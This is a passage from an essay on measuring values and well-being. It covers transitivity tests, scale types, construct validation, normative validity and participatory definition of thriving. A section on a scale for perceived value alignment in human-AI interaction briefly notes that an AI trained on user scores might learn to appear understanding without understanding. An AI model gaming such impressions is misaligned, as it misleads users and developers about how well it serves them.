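Tyumeneva, Sudorgina and colleagues (2022), in *Ordering motivation and Likert scale ratings*, tested whether motives meet the most basic condition, transitivity. University students chose between pairs of reasons for attending classes, such as interest in learning and fear of trouble with the study office, and could answer that two reasons were equally important. They also compared themselves, their mothers and their best friends in age, height and weight. The researchers dropped five students who rated themselves as old as their mothers or older, which left 247. They found that 8% of the triads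 of motives were intransitive, three times the 2.6% rate for physical attributes. Some failures are therefore due to carelessness, and a count of violations is hard to interpret without a baseline. Still, the rate for motives was well above that baseline, and about a third of the students broke transitivity at least once.

Some of these students may have had a clear order of motives but misread the statements. When the researchers asked which type of motive each statement expressed, 38% of the students disagreed with the questionnaire's classification at least once, and these students were more likely to give intransitive answers or to call motives equal. The students also rated the statements from 1 to 5 in the usual way. Where a student had a ranking, the ratings mostly agreed with it, but the researchers found no size of gap between ratings that would identify the students without one.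 A questionnaire that collects only ratings will therefore produce an orderly profile even for students who have no consistent ranking.

Double cancellation is harder to test, because each check combines several uncertain comparisons. In *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, Student and Read (2025) simulated test answers. Some came from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. That formula is additive, so any violations were noise. Other simulated tests broke the model because some items separated strong from weak candidates much more sharply than others. With 1,000 people and 20 items of similar difficulty, the average rate of violations was 5.7% for the additive data and 8.7% for the badly non-additive data. With 250 people, the rates were 12.9% and 14.3%, and with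 250 people and 50 items they were nearly identical. Researchers can therefore test for additive structure, but not in a typical small study. This weakens the complaint that Michell's demand is impossible to meet, though it also means that most existing scores lack such evidence.

### The quarrel over averages

Stevens listed the statistics he considered appropriate for each scale. He allowed medians for ordinal scales, but means only for interval and ratio scales. He added that most scales psychologists use are ordinal, and that averaging scores on them, though "illegal", often "leads to fruitful results". He saw little point in outlawing the practice. Some of his followers were stricter, and the dispute has continued. Hand mentions a study of statistical consultancy which found that people disagreed about the level of measurement more than about anything else.

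Many statisticians object that their methods make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, but none about where the numbers came from. A t-test compares two means correctly whatever the numbers stand for. Hand accepts this point, with limits, and illustrates it with rocks. A geologist ranks ten rocks by seeing which scratches which, and numbers them from 1 to 10. Any new rock gets the number of the softest reference rock that can scratch it. For a representational theorist, the mean hardness of a pile of rocks is meaningless, because the numbers represent only the order. But another geologist with the same ten reference rocks could repeat the calculation and use it to predict the average for other piles.

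Hand concludes that the two sides usually have different aims. Someone who wants to predict may average whatever predicts well, while someone who wants to understand what the numbers represent has to use only calculations that the scale supports. This seems right. If a charity finds that mean benevolence ratings predict who will volunteer, the spacing of the codes doesn't matter much, because the prediction can be judged by whether it works. But if a newspaper reports that people in one country care more about others than people in another do, it is making a claim about the people, and a reader is entitled to ask it to show that the claim would hold under a different coding.

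### Rizza's defence

Rizza thinks that philosophers have misunderstood the theory by treating it as a rulebook, and he replies to three of them. Heilmann describes it as a library of theorems that scientists may happen to find useful, Philippi objects that it imposes outside restrictions on research, and Tal criticises it as an unrealistic account of how people measure, especially in physics. Rizza agrees with Tal that physicists do not build their scales this way, but he argues that the mathematics grew out of problems that experimenters, above all in psychology, already had.

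In one of his examples, from research on hearing, experimenters played people two sounds and asked them to produce a third midway between them in loudness. The result depended on which sound came first. An ordinary average is the same in either order, so it could not represent what the listeners did, and theorists had to look for a formula that allowed order to matter. Researchers on values could likewise find out how people combine or compare values before choosing a formula for the score.

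In an exchange with Rizza, Philippi points out that researchers often know more than the order of the answers but less than the exact size of the steps. They might have reason to believe, for example, that the steps never get bigger towards the top of the scale. Rizza replies that the theory allows for such intermediate cases, and that Philippi need not abandon it. In the example of groups A and B, this assumption rules out recoding 1, 3 and 4 as 1, 3 and 10, because the last step would be larger than the ones before it. Group A then keeps its lead under every remaining recoding. Moving from 3 down to 1 covers two steps and moving from 3 up to 4 covers only one, so B always loses more from its low answer than it gains from its high one. If researchers can defend this modest assumption about the scale, they can make a comparison that order alone would not support.

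Rizza warns that without some such belief, anyone can manipulate an average of ordinal data at will by stretching or shrinking the gaps between ranks. His defence is persuasive because it uses the theory to find out which assumptions a conclusion needs, but it does not show that researchers on values have usually checked them.

### Which relations matter

A representation can be faithful and still measure the wrong thing. Hand borrows an example from the philosopher Brian Ellis, in which people join rods at right angles instead of end to end. A 3-metre rod and a 4-metre rod joined this way match a 5-metre rod laid between their far ends. The lengths do not add up, but their squares do, since 9 + 16 = 25. Squared length therefore represents this operation as faithfully as length represents joining rods end to end. The theorems apply equally to both, and people choose between them according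 to what they want to do with the rods.

The choice of scale is harmless for rods, because both scales put them in the same order. Hunger is a harder case. Hand observes that a researcher could measure it by the amount of food an animal eats, which has a ratio scale, or with equal justification by the logarithm of that amount. Either way, the number is at best an ordinal measure of hunger. Similarly, someone who gives £100 gives twice as much as someone who gives £50, but isn't necessarily twice as benevolent.

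With benevolence, even the order of people depends on which relation the researcher chooses. A researcher could rank people by the share of their income that they give away, or by how kind their friends consider them. Both rankings might be transitive and connected, in which case numbers could represent each of them faithfully. But a donor who gives much of his income to famine relief and neglects his friends would be near the top of the first ranking and near the bottom of the second. The researcher can't use a representation theorem to decide which ranking measures benevolence, and needs other evidence and arguments.

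## The view that a score is valid when evidence supports its interpretation

A researcher deciding whether to rank people's benevolence by their donations or by their kindness to friends can check each ranking against other evidence. Most people expect a benevolent person to visit a sick neighbour and to have a reputation for generosity. If the people at the top of only one ranking fit these expectations, the researcher has a reason to prefer that ranking. Psychologists call this kind of checking construct validation, and it is the usual way to defend a questionnaire.

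Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the method its classic form. They had sat on an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what publishers should find out about a test before releasing it. Some tests could be checked against an obvious standard. For example, an employer who tests how well applicants handle blocks can check whether high scorers become better workers. Tests of traits such as rigidity had no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl saw no reason to trust a psychiatrist's rating of rigidity more than a test. They describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

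### A network of expectations

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test on which students' scores correlate at .50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety, but it could also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat at the news too. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine further results. The scores correlate at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and at .68 with an established anxiety scale. Patients diagnosed with anxiety have the highest average score and psychopaths the lowest. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Each result has other possible explanations, but proneness to anxiety is consistent with all of them.

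Cronbach and Meehl called the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable events its nomological network. They held that this network gives the construct its meaning, so psychologists will know exactly what anxiety is only when they know all the laws that involve it. They deliberately departed from operationalism, which equates a construct with the operations used to measure it. A psychologist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need will not equate it with the time since the last feeding, because an animal that has been running needs more food than one that has been asleep.

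People can also come to trust a measure over the standard that first justified it. Psychologists originally valued Binet's intelligence test because its results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists would ask what was distorting the teachers' judgement. In the same way, people came to trust thermometers over their sense of touch. Both changes were reasonable only because other evidence for the new measures had built up.

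When a prediction fails, the network makes it harder to tell what went wrong. Suppose researchers expect people with high benevolence scores to give blood more often, but find no difference. The questionnaire may not measure benevolence, benevolent people may be no more willing than others to give blood, or the study may have been a poor test because the clinic opened only during working hours. Cronbach and Meehl let researchers choose which part to revise, but require them to test the revision on new data. Until they have done so, nobody should use the questionnaire to make decisions about people.

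The method also requires the people who use a construct to accept much the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it does not. This problem is worse for value words. Two researchers who disagree about whether benevolence includes concern for strangers will also disagree about whether to expect high scorers to give to famine relief.

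Few constructs have anything like a full network of laws. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, reports fairly general agreement that nobody has found such networks in education or the social sciences. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use networks to quantify validity, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

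### Kinds of evidence

Researchers now distinguish several kinds of evidence. The table shows how each might apply to a benevolence questionnaire.

| Evidence | What researchers check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the items cover the construct and nothing else | Experts look for parts of benevolence that the items leave out |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with measures of the same or related things | Friends' ratings of kindness rise with the scores |
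| Discriminant | Whether scores stay apart from measures of other things | Scores hardly correlate with vocabulary |
| Predictive | Whether scores forecast later events | High scorers are more likely to visit a sick colleague next year |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores | Job applicants exaggerate their kindness once an employer uses the questionnaire |

A higher correlation is not always better evidence that a score is valid. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church on which church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. Psychologists would have doubted the scale if the two groups had scored the same, but they would also have doubted it if the scores had separated the groups perfectly, because some people go to church without much enthusiasm and others feel warmly about it but stay at home.

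Correlations can sometimes set limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variance that two measures share. Suppose a psychologist defines creativity as independent of knowledge and finds that a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at .60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then tentatively at least .60² = 36% does reflect it. The proportion that reflects creativity therefore lies between 36% and 84%, though the upper limit depends entirely on the psychologist's definition.

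### Five statements about life

The Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues published in 1985, is one of the most popular measures of well-being. Respondents rate how far they agree with five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", on a seven-point scale. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) use this measure to show what validation looks like in practice.

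Diener's team first used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions, called factors, that account for the correlations between items. A single factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the answers. If every pair of the five items had the same correlation, r, the first factor would account for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance in the simplest version of the calculation. That share would be 20% for five unrelated items and 100% for five identical ones. A share of 66% corresponds to an r of about .58, so people who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others.

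A researcher who thinks the five statements measure one thing should expect this result, but the result doesn't show what that thing is. Five questions about a person's salary would probably produce one strong factor too. Alexandrova and Haybron note that when psychologists say a factor "explains" the answers, they mean only that it summarises them.

The team therefore compared the scores with other measures. As they had predicted, the scores correlated highly with other questionnaires that ask people to judge their lives, and less with measures of emotion or self-esteem alone. They also had ratings from long interviews with 53 elderly people in Illinois, which correlated with the scores at .43. Psychologists regard a correlation of this size as adequate, though it means the two measures share only about 18% of their variance. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere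 from about .18 to .63.

The interview ratings measured how active the people remained and how far they directed their own learning, not how satisfied they were. A man content to sit in his garden all day might score high on the scale and low in the interview, and both scores would be correct. The correlation supports the scale only if we already accept a small piece of theory, that active old people are more satisfied with their lives.

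Researchers have also asked whether the answers reflect anything stable. *Measurement Scepticism, Construct Validation, and Methodology of Well-Being Theorising* (Lange and Grünbaum, 2023) cites experiments in which people rated their lives more highly after finding a dime, or when a disabled person was in the room. If such minor circumstances made a large difference, the scale would mostly record passing moods and comparisons. But some later studies found that most effects of this kind are small or absent. Overall, the evidence reasonably supports interpreting the score as a measure of how favourably people judge their lives, though this does not settle whether it measures their well-being.

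### From tests to interpretations

Many specialists hold that tests are neither valid nor invalid in themselves, because the same score can support one conclusion and not another. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The psychologist Samuel Messick developed this idea into a general theory in the 1970s and 1980s. He defined validity as a judgement of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. In his view, validity is a matter of degree and can change with new evidence.

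Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a procedure. Hathcoat explains that Kane asks the users of a test to set out every step from the answers to the final decision, then look for evidence on each step. If a lecturer writes 20 questions on statistics and uses the marks only to grade her own course, she mainly needs to check that the questions match what she taught. If her university uses the same marks to decide who has an aptitude for statistics, it needs much stronger evidence.

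Consider a minister who says that a housing programme improved tenants' well-being because their life satisfaction scores rose. Her argument has at least four steps:

1. The tenants' answers reflect how they judge their lives.
2. The five statements capture satisfaction with life in general.
3. The programme caused the rise in scores.
4. People who are more satisfied with their lives are better off.

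Factor analysis and correlations with other questionnaires are relevant to the first two steps, and a comparison with tenants outside the programme would be relevant to the third. The fourth is partly a claim about what is good for people. Kane's procedure is useful here because it prevents good evidence for the early steps from making the last one seem well supported.

Messick and Kane also count the consequences of using a test as part of its validity, which is more controversial. Some consequences change what a score reflects. If an employer starts rejecting applicants with low benevolence scores, applicants will describe themselves as kinder than they are, and the scores will partly measure their skill at doing so. But a swindler might use an accurate benevolence test to find people who are easy to exploit, which would be a good reason to keep the test away from him even though it wouldn't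 make the test less accurate.

### A scale for perceived value alignment

In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (October 2026), Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues used the standard methods to build a scale for perceived value alignment. They define this as the extent to which people think an AI system's values, goals and preferences match their own, after interacting with it and seeing how it behaves. They collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires on subjects such as teamwork between people and AI, reworded them to suit any system, and removed duplicates and irrelevant items, which left 274. Seven experts rated the relevance of each item, and the team kept the 106 whose average rating was above the midpoint.

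About 600 people then watched or read one of six scenes, such as a ride in a self-driving car, and rated all 106 items. In the factor analysis, two common rules for choosing the number of factors gave eight and six, but the team chose two because a plot of the results levelled off after the second. They named one factor value understanding, with items such as "can put itself in my shoes", and the other value manifestation, with items such as "led me away from what I wanted". A 13-item version fitted the answers of just over 250 new participants well.

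The scores mostly matched the team's predictions. Value manifestation correlated at .64 with trust in the system, at −.54 with finding it creepy, and at only .17 with a general liking for technology. In another test, some people saw a car make a careful left turn and others saw a risky one. Two other groups read about a travel assistant that planned a trip either to London, England, or by mistake to London, Ontario. Value manifestation scores were 0.8 standard deviations higher for the careful car than for the risky one, and almost a full standard deviation higher for the correct city than for the wrong one. The differences in value understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45.

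These results support reading the score as a user's impression of how well a system served her, but they give weaker support to calling it "value alignment". The assistant that chose Ontario also ignored the traveller's budget, but someone could mark it down for the wrong city alone, and an assistant can choose the wrong city while giving priority to everything she cares about. Among the parts of the trust questionnaire, reliability and competence correlated most strongly with value manifestation, at .67. The team had predicted this, but we would expect the same result if the value manifestation items mostly measured poor performance.

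The split between the factors may also come partly from the wording of the items. All five items for value manifestation are complaints, and all eight for value understanding are favourable. People who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on value understanding and, because the team reversed the scores for complaints, low on value manifestation. One favourable item was grouped with the complaints in the first analysis, but it fitted poorly in the second and the team dropped it.

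Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could try using the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system might then learn to appear understanding rather than to understand. They recommend adding measures of behaviour that do not depend on the user's impression, and rechecking the scale after such training. All their participants came from the US and the UK, so they have not tested measurement invariance across cultures.

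### The attribute must exist and cause the scores

The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks that the theory of validity has become far too complicated. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if two conditions hold:

- The attribute exists.
- Variation in the attribute causes variation in the scores.

Nobody can measure something that does not exist, and if an attribute exists but makes no difference to the scores, the test measures something else or nothing. *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (Borsboom, 2003) compares validity to truth, and validation to testing a theory. Borsboom treats validity as the property being judged, whereas Messick had defined it as the judgement itself. For Borsboom, validity therefore doesn't come in degrees or depend on what anyone knows. A thermometer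 that nobody has checked may still respond to temperature. An unreliable test can also be valid, just as a bathroom scale with inconsistent readings still responds to weight.

He also rejects the heavy use of correlations. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but a tape measure does not measure vocabulary. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh point out in *Validity and Truth* that if measurement were only correlation, everything would measure everything else to some extent. Borsboom wants researchers to study how the attribute produces the answers. Hathcoat describes one of his examples, in which children predict which way a balance will tip when weights hang at different distances from the centre. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different ages. A child who counts the weights and ignores the distances should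 fail particular problems, and researchers can check whether this happens. Nobody has a comparably detailed account of how benevolence leads a person to tick "like me".

### Values as causes and values as summaries

Borsboom's conditions are hard to meet if a value is only a summary of many attitudes. Suppose Ana scores high on all four of Schwartz's benevolence portraits. She helps people because her parents taught her to, stays loyal to her friends because she is afraid of being alone, responds to others' needs because she enjoys feeling useful, and forgives because of her religion. Her benevolence score sums up these four attitudes, much as a pupil's average mark sums up her exam results. The average does not cause those results, and similarly Ana's benevolence may not cause any of her answers. Borsboom accepts that researchers cannot construct an attribute out of the scores it causes.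 If benevolence is only a summary, no questionnaire can validly measure it in his sense.

His condition concerns differences between people, so it doesn't require a mechanism called benevolence inside Ana. But people would still have to differ on some real dimension before anyone scored them. Factor analysis offers a partial test. In a model with one latent variable F, a person's answer to portrait i is

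xᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ,

where λᵢ says how strongly the answer depends on F, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to that portrait. If F is all that the answers have in common, then among people with the same F, those who rate themselves as loyal should be no more forgiving than the rest. Researchers can check this, and a failure would count against a single common cause. A good fit would not prove one, because other models can fit the same answers equally well.

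Cronbach and Meehl were more permissive. They allowed a construct to be little more than a description of things that go together, as long as it yields predictions about cases nobody has yet examined. One of their examples is a personality scale that researchers developed with patients diagnosed as psychopathic. Professional actors, hunters who had carelessly shot someone, and pupils whose classmates considered them irresponsible also scored high. Clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results, but Cronbach and Meehl doubted that anyone could write a short description of behaviour that covered both the hunters and the actors.

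Schwartz's theory doesn't settle what values are. Schwartz allows the number of values to vary, which suggests that "benevolence" is partly a convenient label. Such a label can still mark a real difference. People can draw the line between green and blue wherever they like, but the wavelength of light still affects what they see. Similarly, real motives might cause people's survey answers even if nothing in nature separates benevolence from universalism.

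Borsboom's definition is too strict to cover every useful value score, since an accurate summary can be worth having, but it helps show what a researcher has to defend. A researcher who presents benevolence as a cause has to show what produces the answers, while one who presents it as a summary has to justify what goes into it. For well-being, this justification means saying what matters in a person's life.

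### Two measures that both pass

Alexandrova and Haybron think researchers usually avoid saying this. They do not object to construct validation in principle. They describe it as a search for coherence, in which a measure has to fit a plausible theory of the construct, the pattern of people's answers and everything else researchers know. Physicists improved thermometers and the theory of heat together in a similar way. In practice, though, psychologists examine the statistics closely and give very little attention to the theory of well-being.

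Statistics alone cannot show that a measure of well-being is valid, because almost everything seems to correlate with well-being and almost any pattern of correlations can fit common sense. Folklore contains both the view that money buys happiness and the view that it doesn't. Suppose that measure A correlates at .5 with good relationships and at .2 with income, while for measure B the correlations are reversed. A psychologist could call both patterns plausible and declare both measures valid. But if people in a town grew richer and saw their friends less, their well-being might fall according to A and rise according to B.

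Alexandrova and Haybron note that some researchers prefer asking people to evaluate their lives over asking about their emotions, because life evaluations correlate more strongly with income, freedom and good government. But a study of global survey data found that measures of emotion correlated better with whether people had friends to count on, felt respected the day before, or had learned something new. If well-being consists in pleasant experience, the emotional measure could be the better one, and its weak correlation with income would be a finding about income rather than a flaw in the measure. One could object that the two measure different constructs and so don't compete. Alexandrova and Haybron reply that researchers often use both as general measures of well-being.

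They make a similar complaint about PANAS, a popular 20-item questionnaire that measures positive and negative moods. It asks whether people feel attentive, alert and strong, but not whether they feel joy, sadness, anxiety or peace of mind. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and used factor analysis to remove those that added little statistically. This was a sensible way to shorten the list, but it gave the designers no reason to think the remaining words describe what matters most in a person's emotional life.

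Alexandrova and Haybron propose an additional test, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect what is important about its construct. At first they ask only that articles on validation discuss the matter at least briefly, and that a measure lose credit if no theory of well-being treats its construct as important. They say they have not tried to document how widespread the problem is, but both their examples are among the most widely used measures in the field.

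### Can survey data correct a theory of well-being?

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), Alexandrova defends the ideal of construct validation and argues that it can be used to answer people who doubt that well-being can be measured. Lange and Grünbaum reply that this answer works only if theories of what well-being consists in may be revised in light of data.

They imagine two theories of university students' well-being. In the first, students do well when they develop their abilities, and its scale includes questions about self-discovery. In the second, well-being is a balance of pleasant over unpleasant states. The first theory predicts that students with high scores will have better emotional health, but surveys find no connection. The second theory's scale correlates with income, social life and satisfaction, as it should. By the usual logic of validation, researchers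 have reason to prefer the second theory. They must at least be willing to draw such conclusions, because a good result could not raise anyone's confidence in a theory that researchers would keep whatever the surveys found.

Many moral philosophers would refuse to revise a theory of well-being because of survey results. Lange and Grünbaum call them methodological non-naturalists, meaning that they settle what well-being is by reflection, thought experiments and counterexamples. A philosopher of this kind who believes that living well includes developing one's abilities would accept survey evidence that students who do so are not always cheerful, but she would not change her view of living well.

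Alexandrova could answer that only theories about particular groups, such as children or cancer patients, need to change with the data, while general theories of well-being stay as they are. Lange and Grünbaum reply that someone who is sure of a general theory will expect it to settle what is good for children too. Another answer is that sciences advance by correcting theories and instruments together, as physicists did with temperature. But this assumes that well-being is like temperature in this respect, which the philosopher denies.

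Her position has a drawback too. Philosophers disagree about what well-being is, and if no survey can help settle the question, governments have no agreed quantity to measure. Lange and Grünbaum present this as a dilemma and do not resolve it.

Their argument is strong when the construct is well-being itself, but weaker for narrower constructs. If surveys showed that people's satisfaction with work, family and health were barely correlated, psychologists could revise their idea of life satisfaction without taking a position on what makes a life good. Data can also correct the factual beliefs that people bring to a theory of well-being, such as the belief that tenants in damp flats are always miserable. But if a survey found that many of them were cheerful, researchers would still need an argument that those tenants were living well.

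## The view that those affected should help define the measure

Researchers who want to know whether cheerful tenants in damp flats are living well could ask the tenants what they think living well involves. Well-being surveys rarely ask this. They usually ask people how satisfied or happy they are, after researchers have already decided that satisfaction or happiness is what matters. Advocates of participation think the people a score will affect should have a say in that decision.

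### What makes a concept thick

The argument for participation starts from thick concepts such as well-being. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2002), in *Situated Knowledge and the Interplay of Value Judgments and Evidence*, gives three conditions for such a concept:

- People apply it on the basis of empirical facts.
- Applying it supports conclusions about what is good or what someone should do.
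- Interests and values determine which things fall under it.

Anderson had intelligence in mind, but Alexandrova and Fabian show that well-being meets all three conditions. A father judges whether his daughter is well by watching how she eats, sleeps and plays. If he concludes that she isn't, he has a reason to help her. What he watches for also depends on what he thinks is good for her. Sound sleep and having friends are very different, and they count towards her well-being only because both are good for a child.

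A researcher who chooses indicators of well-being has to judge what is good for people, and she cannot make that judgement from data alone. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* (2022) discusses the U-index, the proportion of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, which Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger proposed as a basis for policy. A nurse might spend 30% of her waking hours in an unpleasant state, mostly during work that she considers important. Her brother might spend only 10% of his in one, because he passes his days watching television programmes that he enjoys but considers worthless. He is better off by the U-index. More accurate records of their feelings might correct the percentages, but they could not show whether the importance of her work should count.

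Even a perfect measure of happiness would not remove the problem. Philosophers have proposed that happiness is valuable only if the facts give a person reason to be happy, only if nobody manipulated her into it, or only if she deserves it. A researcher who counts the happiness of a man whose wife is hiding an affair has in effect rejected the first condition, perhaps without noticing.

### Väyrynen's dissent

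Most philosophers assume that the meanings of words like "cruel" and "lewd" include an evaluation. Pekka Väyrynen denied this in a 2013 book. On his account, "lewd" only describes sexual displays that break convention. Listeners infer disapproval because they know that people who use the word usually disapprove of such displays. Similarly, someone who hears that a man had a drink at a party will infer that it was alcoholic, although "drink" doesn't mean that.

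Bedke (2014), reviewing Väyrynen's book *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty*, identifies two main arguments. First, people who see nothing wrong with explicit sexuality avoid calling a concert lewd, but they also avoid denying that it is lewd or asking whether it is. If the disapproval were part of what the sentence asserts, they could avoid it by denying the sentence, just as saying that a concert is not expensive avoids saying that it is. Second, Väyrynen thinks a speaker can say, without misusing any word, that whether or not a concert is lewd, it isn't bad in any way that has to do with sexual display.

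Bedke largely grants the argument from denials and questions, but the "whether or not" sentence sounds wrong to him. He also notes that speakers can easily mention a drink and add that they don't mean an alcoholic one, but they can hardly call a concert lewd and add that they mean nothing bad by it. He suspects that disapproval is a fixed part of the meaning of "lewd", although it doesn't affect whether sentences containing the word are true. *How Are Thick Terms Evaluative?*, another reply to Väyrynen, argues that many thick concepts entail evaluations.

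Researchers can leave this dispute open. Even if Väyrynen is right that they can describe well-being without praising it, they still have to choose what to describe, and readers will still infer that more of it is better. Well-being also seems a harder case for him than lewdness, because many people enjoy a lewd joke and see nothing bad in it, but it is hard to understand someone who says that a policy raised tenants' well-being and did them no good.

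### Who should make the judgement?

Alexandrova and Fabian think researchers have three options. They can turn the word into a technical term and drop the evaluation, as Nagel's distinction seemed to allow. They can make the value judgement themselves and defend it. Or they can settle the judgement through a legitimate political process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect.

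Many well-being researchers decide for themselves what well-being means. Economists have traditionally equated it with getting what one prefers, and psychologists with a state of mind. Some researchers call their choice democratic. Alexandrova and Fabian quote economists who favour life satisfaction partly because it lets each person judge her life by whatever she considers important. But nobody asked the respondents whether satisfaction is a fair summary of well-being, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 can express their views. In *Anna Alexandrova on Measuring Well-Being and Alternatives to Technocracy*, Hear This Idea's summary of a podcast interview, Alexandrova says life satisfaction sums up how well people think they are doing, but "is not a summary of what you think matters". A tenant might rate her life at 8 and still care more about whether the council allocates flats fairly than about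 raising her score to 9.

The case for defining well-being through a political process rests on the power that comes with defining it. A researcher who makes "well-being" a technical term neglects her responsibility to foresee how others might misuse her work. One who decides alone what it means claims more authority than she has, because no definition is clearly better than all the others, and knowledge of what makes a life go well is spread across many people. A theory's distinguished history doesn't show that the people she studies share its values, even if she has read Aristotle and Bentham carefully.

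Economists in Britain found that mental illness was the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. If officials make therapy a condition of unemployment benefit, a man may have to attend sessions to keep his income, based on a definition of well-being that nobody discussed with him.

Alexandrova and Fabian do not require participation in every case. They accept technical terms in theoretical work that is far from any application, and they let researchers choose a definition themselves if the result holds under every plausible one. For example, a drug that stops severe pain will probably improve patients' moods, satisfaction and ability to function, so it matters little which of these researchers use to define well-being.

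### Nussbaum's list

Philosophers who favour the capability approach have had a similar debate. They judge how well people are doing by what they are free to do and be, such as whether they can get enough food, an education or the chance to travel. Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten central capabilities, and argued that promoting capabilities is the best way to respect citizens' autonomy. Her argument is plausible up to a point, because people can choose not to use a capability they have. But critics object that she wrote the list without consulting the people it was for. Alexandrova and Fabian agree that she appeals to democratic legitimacy without establishing it, and report that many capability theorists now work out the content through interviews and discussions with communities.

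The critics have a point, because being free to ignore an item on the list doesn't give people a say in which items the government pays for. But a list from outside can usefully include things people may not think to mention, such as education for girls in a village where no girl has ever gone to school.

### How Turn2us defined thriving

Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, gives emergency grants, helps people claim welfare benefits and campaigns for policy changes. Its staff wanted to know what thriving means for people in financial hardship, and whether the charity's work helped its clients thrive. They invited Alexandrova and Fabian to help develop a definition and a measure by co-production, in which researchers share power over the definition with the people it concerns.

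Alexandrova and Fabian base their version of co-production on Bradburn and colleagues' three stages of measurement. People who have lived through hardship know most about what the concept should include, and also know what it is like to fill in the forms. Researchers know the existing theories and how to build a scale. Staff know which questions they can reasonably ask a client. Everyone may comment on every stage, and no group has the final say.

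The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, in which about 1,550 people ranked several descriptions of thriving, each taken from a different academic theory. Respondents favoured being in a good mental state, having things like income, health and education, and being free and capable with supportive relationships. They were less drawn to satisfying their desires or expressing a unique personality. Among mental states, they put good moods below a sense of purpose, freedom from anxiety and satisfaction with life.

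A working group of 12 then took over. Five members worked for Turn2us, three were academics and four had experienced financial hardship. The project paid those four the London Living Wage for their time. Members interviewed people from the other groups about what thriving meant to them. After 23 interviews, the academics looked for common themes and presented them to the whole group, which questioned and revised them. The group also rejected the academics' early models as too technical.

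The group took its draft to the charity's board, and then to a workshop with at least ten more people who had lived through hardship. Most of their suggestions were about the wording. Finally, Turn2us asked its newsletter readers whether the report reflected their experience. They gave it an average of 4.06 out of 5, but only 17 people replied, so we can conclude little from this about the charity's clients in general.

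Turn2us' *Thriving* (2021) presents the result as a tree.

| Part of thriving | Part of the tree | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Roots and soil | Secure housing, health, support, access to benefits and legal help, and time to plan; also freedom from racism, domestic violence and stigma |
| Process | Trunk and branches | Finding out which work, friends and way of life suit oneself |
| Outcomes | Leaves and flowers | Strong relationships, control over one's life, competence, purpose and a sense of peace |

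The process is the least familiar part. One participant had been a successful but unfulfilled sales executive. While staying in a homeless shelter, he had the chance to try art, discovered that he loved it, and went on to act and make videos. A questionnaire about his income or mood would not have recorded this.

The outcomes overlap with self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships. But that theory barely covers housing or justice, which participants stressed. In the interviews, participants rarely mentioned pleasure, life satisfaction or even happiness, which many well-being questionnaires measure. This finding needs some caution because one of the two academics who analysed the interviews, and who also conducted some of them, had already argued in print against defining well-being as mood or life satisfaction. The academics later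 acknowledged the possible bias and made their data public. The finding also contrasts with the first survey, in which a larger group rated good mental states highly.

Existing scales also failed for practical reasons. A survey of capabilities takes too long for someone who urgently needs money. The charity had tried asking about life satisfaction, but the answers were not sensitive enough to changes in clients' circumstances after it helped them.

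The project did not produce a validated scale to replace these. The group drafted some possible questions, and one of the more promising was whether people have the time, space and resources to plan for the future. Alexandrova and Fabian say they worked mostly on defining thriving and less on turning it into numbers. Their project is good evidence that people without academic training can help define a value, but it doesn't yet show that anyone can turn such a definition into a reliable score.

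### Ethics in the definition of depression

Specialists in testing already consider ethics when they ask whether a test is biased or its use does harm. Rodriguez Duque, Tal and Barbic (2023), in *The role of ethical and social values in psychosocial measurement*, argue that ethical judgement also belongs in the definition of the construct. They worked with Foundry, a network of health centres for people aged 12 to 24 in British Columbia. Its staff use the PHQ-9, a questionnaire whose nine items match the symptoms of depression in the American psychiatric manual. One item mentions trouble concentrating on a newspaper, which few teenagers read. Foundry could easily reword that item, but the whole questionnaire would still be about problems, while Foundry's therapists also try to build on young people's strengths.

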